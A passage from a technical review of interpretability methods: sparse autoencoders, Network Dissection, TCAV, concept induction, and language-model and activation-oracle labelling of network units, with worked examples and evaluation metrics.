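The function $\sigma$ replaces negative or small values with zero, so most entries stay off. Each $d_i$ is the direction that entry $i$ contributes when it is on. Training minimises a loss, which in the basic version, with an optional last term, is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

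The first term penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. This term alone could not determine the list, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activations. The second term penalises each active entry in proportion to its strength, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Researchers fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, since training could otherwise lower this penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. The last term helps bring back entries that have stopped activating by training them to rebuild what the others missed. A popular version called TopK has no second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

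An SAE thus assumes that activations are sums of a few directions and that the network uses the sum with the smallest penalty. The example above shows how the second assumption can fail. Rebuilding a horse with lettering from separate entries requires both at strength 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry pointing at (−0.26, 0.97) gives the same result with a penalty of $\lambda$. If the two directions were at right angles, a single entry would still reduce the penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. In a collection with many tagged horses, the SAE could therefore learn an entry for "horse with lettering".

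### Lists that change with size and seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such entries are the network's own units. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further. The experiments used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries, most of them trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

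To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which showed that it had been incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries had one for "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other entries duplicated what the smaller SAE already covered, sometimes splitting it into finer pieces. Earlier researchers had also seen this splitting when an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three entries in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text.

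To test whether entries are divisible, they trained another SAE on the directions of the 49,152 entries in one list. It decomposed the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of such parts, a language model chose the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a network may use a direction as a whole even if it resembles a sum of others. The evidence that lists are incomplete is stronger than this evidence that entries are divisible.

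Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical list. They leave open whether a canonical list exists, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different entries if their training starts from different random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed and paired each entry of one with an entry of another. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Two SAEs with about 32,000 entries on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B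 shared 30%.

Longer lists overlapped less, and across nine seeds about 35% of the entries appeared in only one SAE. Some of these still had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. An accurate label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would produce the same entry. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the entries as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a full inventory of what the model uses.

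### Planted features and random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The planted features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Four kinds of SAE were given the correct number of entries and the correct average number of active ones. When some planted features were common and others rare, as in real text, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

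When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was feasible. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

Real models offer no such answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones in which they had fixed some of the numbers at random. These are their results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

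| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one entry | Changing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels scored 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. An SAE can therefore score well on the usual tests without having learned its directions freely.

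The baselines are less random than they sound, though. In the two with restricted directions, the encoder still learns which inputs activate each entry, and label scores depend on this. Directions "near their random start" have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6, about thirty times what chance typically gives in 2,304 dimensions. No single baseline matches the trained SAE everywhere, since the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. Over repeated runs on several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 for changing facts.

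The tests may also be too insensitive to show a difference. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard collection of SAE tests, advised against using two of them, and found the others noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". The results on planted features are stronger evidence against the SAEs themselves, because the misses can be seen directly.

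### Defences of sparse autoencoders

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed reply on instability, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on GPT-2. On average, an entry had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the entries had one in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These numbers look better than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the SAEs had fewer entries and the matching rule compared only decoder directions.

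Removing a random sample of the stable entries damaged the reconstruction, and GPT-2's prediction of the next word, far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to surface patterns, and 39% of their labels mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable ones. With more training, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Stability also distinguished GPT-2 from a randomly initialised copy, whereas label scores did not do so reliably.

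Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable entries are more than noise, because as a group they span much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced the effect with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the SAEs found these in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and their entries reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features sharing a plane can produce unstable entries, but not that this explains every unstable entry in a real model.

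An analyst can therefore train several SAEs and label only the entries that recur. Training just one may be enough, which would save compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) used a single run to predict which TopK entries are stable. Entries whose directions have many close neighbours were more likely to recur.

However, the most important entries may be the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five models whose activations stretch strongly along one direction because a few values are extremely large. The 50 most important entries recurred across runs only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole list, because each run covered the stretched direction with different entries. An analyst would naturally start with these 50. The finding is compatible with the results of Gerasimov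 and colleagues, who removed random samples and so measured the typical entry. Zhang and Wang also found that the entries with the largest share of the activation were harder to interpret and more often redundant.

### Subspaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs differently in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, arguing that many concepts do not lie along single lines. If a concept occupies a plane or a curved surface, several sets of directions describe it equally well, so we should expect training runs with different seeds to find different sets. In that case, the right unit to explain is the whole subspace.

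Days of the week are the standard example of a feature that needs more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that language models' activations arrange the days in a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circle to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. If the seven days are evenly spaced, adding two days means turning by about 103°. A single direction cannot represent this rotation. For instance, if the circle has radius 1, Tuesday and Thursday both have a projection of 0.62 onto the direction through Wednesday.

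Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs break such shapes into fragments. Some entries respond to a narrow stretch of the curve and others overlap, so labelling them one by one does not reveal the shape. They propose grouping entries by which ones activate together or exclude each other.

Explaining a subspace assumes that the points between the known examples mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this assumption on the days of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activations at an early layer around the circle of days in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

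The label "day of the week" fits this subspace, but "time of the week" does not, because the points between Wednesday and Thursday do not stand for Wednesday evening. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activations in the direction expected for a time of day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas moving them off the circle, along the direction in which late and early times differ, changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, too, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

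### Training neurons that are easier to label

Researchers can train a network to have good units to explain, instead of searching for them in a finished network. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of the model's five layers contains a block of 8,192 neurons, but on each word only the eight most active neurons pass on their values. The block's output is exactly the sum of those eight neurons' contributions, so they are certainly the network's own units.

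One test of how easy the neurons are to label has a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which of 20 new text samples activate it. The Sparse Transformer scored 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. A conventional dense model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605. A dense model with as many neurons as the Sparse Transformer scored 0.667, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the gain.

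The score shows that short descriptions usually distinguish text that activates a neuron from text that does not. It is less informative about weak activations because the test over-represented samples with strong ones. Part of the gain may also come from the average neuron being active on only one word in a thousand, since rarely active neurons may be easier to describe. The score also does not show that predictions depend on the labelled neurons, which takes a separate test. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off all but a chosen set of at most 50 neurons, the expected next word kept at least 95% of its probability for 14 of 15 prompts.

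The Sparse Transformer's neurons are easier to interpret, but it needs eight times as many of them as the dense model to predict text equally well. It is also far smaller than current language models, and its neurons stand for things like loud sounds, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a story. It is unknown whether neurons for abstract reasoning would be as easy to label.

The model's units are known, so it can also be used to test whether SAEs find them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of a middle layer, with the correct number of entries and of active entries. On average, a neuron's contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.465 with the closest SAE entry. The average was 0.709 for a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. These results are the clearest evidence that an SAE can miss a network's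 units even when the network stores information exactly as the SAE assumes.

They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, as expected under superposition. One dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that promotes body parts after "own" with another that promotes expressions of time after "upon".

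## Matching network units to labelled examples, ontologies and words

Some methods start from a unit in the network and search a set of concepts for the best match. Others start from a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it. The concepts may come from a collection of annotated pictures, a formal hierarchy or the whole English language, and much of what can go wrong depends on this choice.

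### Comparing activations with outlined objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the search for a label into a comparison of masks. They worked with the filters of image networks, each of which produces a coarse map of activations, one number for every location in the photograph. They also merged several annotated image collections into one called Broden, which marks where 1,197 concepts appear, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Labelling a filter takes five steps:

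1. Run every photograph through the network and record the filter's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its photograph and keep the pixels above the threshold. They form the filter's mask $M$.
4. Compare $M$ with the mask $L$ of each concept over the whole collection.
5. Give the filter the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the match exceeds 0.04.

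The match is the intersection over union, the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a filter is active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two masks share 500. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25, well above the cut-off. With masks of these sizes, 97 shared pixels would be enough to label the filter "lamp", even though over 90% of its active pixels would then lie outside lamps.

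The cut-off has to be low because the threshold is set so that each filter is active on only about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 10% of pixels therefore cannot score much above 0.05, even if the filter never responds to anything else. This means a low score can result from either a poor match or a large object.

Once the annotated images exist, the method needs only one pass of them through the network and no training. The quality of its labels varies with the layer. Among filters that people could describe consistently in the last filter layer of AlexNet, an early image network, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. For such filters in the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people. The method's score was low there because Broden had names for too few of the simple colour and texture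 patterns that first-layer filters detect.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the filters of one layer with random mixtures of them, which leaves the information in the layer intact. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single neurons in this image network were therefore much better units than arbitrary directions, though they may be poor units in language models.

A filter whose concept is missing from the annotated images tends to get the nearest available label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled the same 123 neurons with two different parts of Broden, and 60 of them got very different labels. Neuron 239 matched "pool table" on one part, with a score of 0.069, and "horse" on the other, with 0.171. The label from one part usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that most of these differences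 don't come from polysemantic neurons responding to both concepts.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A filter may also respond to something that takes several listed concepts to describe. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore searched for logical formulas that combine concepts. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas found so far with every concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts.

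On the 512 filters in the last layer of a scene recognition network, the average intersection over union rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas. For example, the best single label for filter 106 was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best long formula scored 0.17 and joined pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, while excluding football fields. The filter responds to sports grounds in general, which is not clear from the label "bullring".

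Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful combinations had no name in the data. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" lists objects that share vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate, so a person had to identify that concept by looking at the images.

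The method also works on text, with words and parts of speech as the basic concepts. In a network that decides whether one sentence contradicts another, Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responds when the second sentence contains a verb like "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping". In the training data, such verbs often go with contradiction. The easier a neuron in this network was to describe, the less accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60), so a neuron that is easy to describe may have learned a crude shortcut. In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

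Beam search can discard the parts of a good formula too early. "White" and "cat" may each overlap too little with a filter for white cats to reach the top ten, although "cat AND white" would fit it well. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, removed this error with an algorithm that estimates the best score any extension of a formula could reach and skips those that cannot lead to the best one. This makes a complete search feasible under the usual restrictions on how formulas grow. They found that 10–40% of beam search's formulas were not the best available when concepts overlap, as colours and objects do. The guarantee covers only annotated concepts, so the algorithm could not have returned "vertical rails", which was not annotated.

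### Fitting a direction to examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that starts from a concept. The analyst defines the concept by collecting examples of it, so no fixed list is necessary. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier to tell apart their activations at some layer. The resulting direction $v$ is the concept activation vector.

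Next comes a directional derivative, which measures how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on a photograph $x$, and $h$ for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive:

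$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

A score near 1 means that stripes consistently push the network towards "zebra", a score near 0 means that they consistently push it away, and a score near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction many times, typically 500, with fresh random pictures. They discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of random directions.

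The choice of examples can change the answer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one set of striped pictures gives the direction (0.8, 0.6) while another gives (0.28, 0.96). These are the sensitivities for four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity, first set | Sensitivity, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.50 | −0.20 |
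| C | (1.5, −0.8) | 0.72 | −0.35 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| TCAV score | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Stripes appear to support "zebra" every time with the first set but appear not to matter with the second, even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Real directions can differ far more. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted directions for 32 concepts on two image collections, and the two versions of a concept had an average similarity below 0.1. The classifiers still separated the concepts well, so good separation does not show that a direction is the right one. One likely cause of the low similarity is that the collections differ in content, with dogs in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other.

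The classifier's direction can also be misleading when the examples are good, for the same reason that suppressor variables mislead attribution methods. Suppose one neuron carries the concept plus a disturbance and another carries only the disturbance. The classifier's direction is then proportional to (1, −1), but strengthening the concept changes only the first neuron, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). If a class score depends only on the second neuron and rises with it, the concept has no effect on the score. But the score's derivative along (1, −1) is always negative, so TCAV gives a score of 0, which indicates a consistently negative influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrated such errors on constructed examples and concluded that the usual way of fitting the direction can produce arbitrary scores.

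One remedy is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures, which gives (1, 0) in this example. This does not help if the concept pictures also share something else, such as a photographer's tag.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variation in TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off as the number of random pictures grew. This is likely because some photographs have a sensitivity close to zero, so a tiny shift in the direction turns them from a yes into a no. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that equals 0.5 at zero sensitivity and approaches 0 or 1 as the sensitivity moves away from zero. With a moderate setting (α = 1), the two scores in the example become 0.82 and 0.65 instead of 1 and 0.5. They also advise using all the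 pictures to fit one direction, whereas analysts usually split them to fit several directions and average the scores.

Kim and colleagues tested the original method, TCAV, on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure separately. They trained the networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, and then measured accuracy on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should fail on these. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of such networks identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

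They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the concept of a certain kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although doctors associate these aneurysms with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to make it give the aneurysms less weight. The explanation was in terms an expert uses, and it conflicted with her knowledge where the network was making mistakes.

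TCAV needs little data, and 30 pictures per concept were sometimes enough. But its results depend on the layer used, and *Explaining Explainability* shows that a concept's direction may be entangled with related concepts or tied to a position in the image. TCAV also uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of a tiny change at one point, so it gives weaker evidence of what the prediction relies on than removing the concept would.

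### Searching an ontology for a description

Concept induction also starts from a neuron, but it uses logical reasoning instead of comparing masks. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of it in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They trained a network to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers, and tried to label the 64 neurons in a layer close to its output.

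For each neuron they made two sets of photographs. The positive set $P$ contains those that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative set $N$ those that activate it to at most 20%. Annotators had already listed the objects in every photograph. Dalal and colleagues linked these objects by name to an ontology $K$, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A search program then looks for a description $E$ that, according to the ontology, applies to the photographs in $P$ and not to those in $N$. Since a perfect description rarely exists, the program ranks the candidates by coverage, the share of photographs they sort correctly:

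$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

Here $K \models E(p)$ means that $E(p)$ follows logically from the ontology and the list of objects in $p$. A hierarchy allows matches that a plain list would not. If half of the active photographs contain beagles and the other half poodles, "dog" follows for all of them.

Coverage is a poor guide to whether a label is right. If 10 photographs activate a neuron and 90 do not, a description that fits 9 of the 10 and 6 of the 90 has a coverage of 0.93, and one that fits none of the photographs still has 0.90. In the experiment, every label had a coverage above 0.96, including "paper towels, jar" for neuron 60, even though no new picture of these things activated that neuron.

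Dalal and colleagues therefore treat each label as a hypothesis and check it on new pictures. They search Google Images for the label and count it as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activate the neuron. For instance, neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", was active on 89% of 186 new crosswalk pictures and on 29% of the pictures they found for other labels.

Of the 50 neurons that responded to anything, 20 had a confirmed label. On a further set of pictures, all of these except the "building" neuron responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to others. The criterion for confirming a label is lenient, because any activation above zero appears to count and the response to other pictures does not matter. The label "central reservation" was confirmed because 96% of pictures of that concept activated the neuron, although 85% of unrelated pictures did too.

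Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, repeated the procedure in 2025 with five sets of scenes. They confirmed 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 labels out of 64 neurons. The lowest number was for the network that had to distinguish the most scenes (50). Neuron 22 stood for skyscrapers in the original study, but its label was "bus" after retraining on the same scenes. This need not count against the method, because training starts from random weights and neuron 22 in one network has no particular connection with neuron 22 in another.

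The method needs annotated photographs, a search through the ontology and new pictures for every label, but an analyst can trace each label back through explicit logical steps. A description can use only the objects that annotators listed and the broader classes above them, so the method's vocabulary is smaller than the ontology's two million classes.

### From an ontology to a justification

Earlier work had linked networks to ontologies in the opposite direction, to justify individual predictions. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three networks to recognise types of train in simple drawings. An ontology defined the types through rules; for example, a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train. The networks were trained only on the drawings and their types, without the ontology.

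For each concept in the ontology, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the network's activations. Each probe required 1,000 labelled drawings. The twelve probes they studied further were 94% to 99.5% accurate and, on average, about as accurate with only 5% of the activations. Four activations out of 10,480 were enough to recognise a "war train".

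A reasoning program then combines the probes' outputs with the rules to find a justification, which is a minimal set of statements from which the network's answer follows. For one drawing, the statements were: the train is long, it is a freight train, a long freight train is defined as a train that is both long and a freight train, and all long freight trains are of type B. For 86% to 94% of the drawings, depending on the network, every justification used only concepts for which the probes' outputs were correct.

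A justification counts as "correct" here if it is true of the drawing. A network that had recognised type B from some quirk of the drawings would get the same justification, as long as the probes could find "long" and "freight" in its activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this and present the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its answer. Their results give some evidence that the networks use the concepts, since concepts irrelevant to a network's task were usually harder to read. Among the exceptions was "long train", which was readable in one network whose task did not require it, because most trains of the type it was learning happened to be long.

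### Labels from image-text models and language models

Most labelling in 2025 and 2026 does not use a fixed list of annotated concepts. For image networks, the usual tool is a model like CLIP, which can score how well any phrase fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common in English, against every picture in an unannotated collection. It then labels each neuron with the word whose scores most closely match the neuron's activations across the pictures. SemanticLens, a tool from 2025, needs no word list. It places each neuron in CLIP's embedding space according to the pictures that activate it most, so an analyst can type a phrase and retrieve the closest neurons.

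Dalal and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on their scene network and also had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, propose labels. GPT-4 received the lists of objects in the activating and non-activating photographs and had to name what set the first group apart. These are the results for five neurons, with the share of new pictures of the label that activated the neuron, followed by the share for pictures of other labels:

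| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89%, 29%) | restaurants (32%, 34%) | street scene (92%, 30%) |
| 8 | shower stall, cistern (100%, 53%) | restaurants (24%, 38%) | bathroom (99%, 48%) |
| 31 | fire escape (77%, 63%) | Mississauga (30%, 57%) | urban street scene (81%, 67%) |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table (89%, 16%) | bedroom (65%, 34%) | living room (95%, 42%) |
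| 56 | flusher, soap dish (90%, 64%) | bedroom (2%, 46%) | toilet brush (95%, 35%) |

By the 80% criterion, GPT-4 had 27 confirmed labels, concept induction 20 and CLIP-Dissect 8. GPT-4's lead comes partly from its choice of general labels. Only two of its confirmed labels, "bicycle" and "toilet brush", name objects. The rest name kinds of scene, many of which are categories that the network had learned to output. A neuron just below the output can be expected to respond to a category such as living rooms. The label "open fireplace, coffee table" comes closer to explaining why the network answers "living room", and it also excludes other pictures better. CLIP-Dissect's label "Mississauga", a city in Canada, is in its word list because the word is common, and it fits a neuron for urban views only because the city has streets.

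The standard way to label units in language models, particularly the features of sparse autoencoders, is to have another language model describe them from examples. An analyst collects the passages on which a unit is most active, marks the words where its activation is high, and asks the model for a short phrase that covers them. OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2023, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method needs no annotations, but it takes at least one model call per unit, which adds up when there are a hundred thousand units.

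Labels typically go wrong because the labelling model is shown only the strongest examples. If a unit responds to all legal citations but most strongly to Supreme Court citations, the label will probably mention the Supreme Court. Language models are also good at finding something that a few passages have in common, whether or not the unit responds to it. This may partly explain why, in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, automatic labels for partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as those for trained ones.

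### Models that put activations into words

Some newer methods use neither labelled examples nor a list of units. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Earlier versions handled narrow tasks, such as describing what a model has inferred about its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on more varied data so that they could answer any kind of question. The oracle is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers insert one activation vector at each placeholder in its prompt and follow these with a question, such as what the text is about.

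*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An answer that doesn't mention deception is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain nothing about it. Oracles also make things up, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence they state gives almost no information about whether their answers are right, as others had reported for ordinary language models. Sampling several answers and keeping only those on which enough samples agree partly remedies this.

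Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, presents a method that gets feedback from the activations themselves. It works like a sparse autoencoder whose list of entries has been replaced by English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $z$ and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector as $\hat{z}$. Training rewards the pair for a close match. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, the reward is

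$$r = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})\big)$$

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −0.2 for a cosine similarity of 0.9. Training two language models in this way costs far more than fitting a direction, but the same paper found that a finished pair also works on lightly retrained versions of the original model, with little loss.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reward depends only on the reconstruction, so a description can earn it without being a good explanation. The paper also points to how training begins. Because training was unstable when both models started as copies of the model under study, the developers first train them on activations paired with summaries that Anthropic's model Claude wrote of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore start out as accounts of the text's content, which may differ from what the model is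 computing about it.

A description can also quote the input text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version in which the verbalizer receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only those last 12 tokens explained 64% of the variation in the activations, against about 80% for the full system, so much of the score could come from copying the input. The paper does not treat this as a major problem so far, because the descriptions did no worse on most of its other tests.

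### Missing names and invented ones

A fixed vocabulary contains only the concepts someone thought to include, so a unit that responds to anything else gets no label or the label of a neighbouring concept, as with the vertical rails. A free vocabulary can name almost anything, so it can also give a unit a label for something the unit does not respond to. A hypothetical unit that responds only to the copyright tag on the horse photographs illustrates how this would affect the different methods.

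Network Dissection would find the right pixels, but unless an annotator had outlined copyright tags, the best match might be the grass in the lower left corner. Concept induction would compare the objects in photographs with and without the tag and probably return "horse" or "saddle". Its check on new pictures would show that the label is wrong, since most pictures of horses have no tag, but would not supply the right one. TCAV could establish the tag's influence with a few dozen examples, provided that someone already suspected the tag.

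A model that freely describes a unit's most activating photographs could label the unit "copyright notice" even if no one had suspected that it responds to them. The model could just as easily write "show jumping", and a reader who had not seen the photographs would find both labels equally convincing.

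## Testing whether a label fits its unit

If "copyright notice" is the right label for the unit that responds to the tag, the unit should be active on a tagged photograph of a car and inactive on an untagged photograph of a horse clearing a hurdle. If "show jumping" is right, the reverse should hold. Tests of labels check such predictions on many inputs.

### Two lists and a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits the tests from 19 earlier studies into one scheme, NeuronEval. Each test compares two lists: the unit's activation on every input in a test collection, and whether the concept in the label is present in each of those inputs. A metric turns the two lists into a score. The inputs can be whole pictures, single pixels or words. The ground truth here is the network's own activations, and a label is good if someone who knew only the label could predict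 them.

The second list can come from an annotated collection, from human raters, or from a model that classifies each input. It can also come from an image generator, in which case an image counts as showing a dog if the prompt was for a dog.

Errors in this list affect the score, and they matter most for rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 dog pictures in a collection of 10,000, so that "dog" is a perfect label. A judge who finds 80 of the dogs and wrongly marks 50 other pictures is right about 99.3% of the collection, but the intersection over union, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, is 80/150 = 0.53. Systematic errors can also raise a score. If an image-text model recognised horses partly by the meadow they stand on, its errors would raise the score of the label "horse" for a unit that responds to meadows.

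Researchers usually compare generated pictures of a concept with ordinary photographs. They count all the photographs as lacking the concept, but some contain it, which adds a source of error.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues show how much the metric matters with a collection of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron is active on pets only, so its list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If $A$ is the set of pictures that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that show the concept, recall and precision are

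$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} $$

Here, recall is the share of activating pictures that show the concept, and precision is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron. Some authors swap the two names. The table also gives the intersection over union (IoU).

| Label | Concept present | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
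| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
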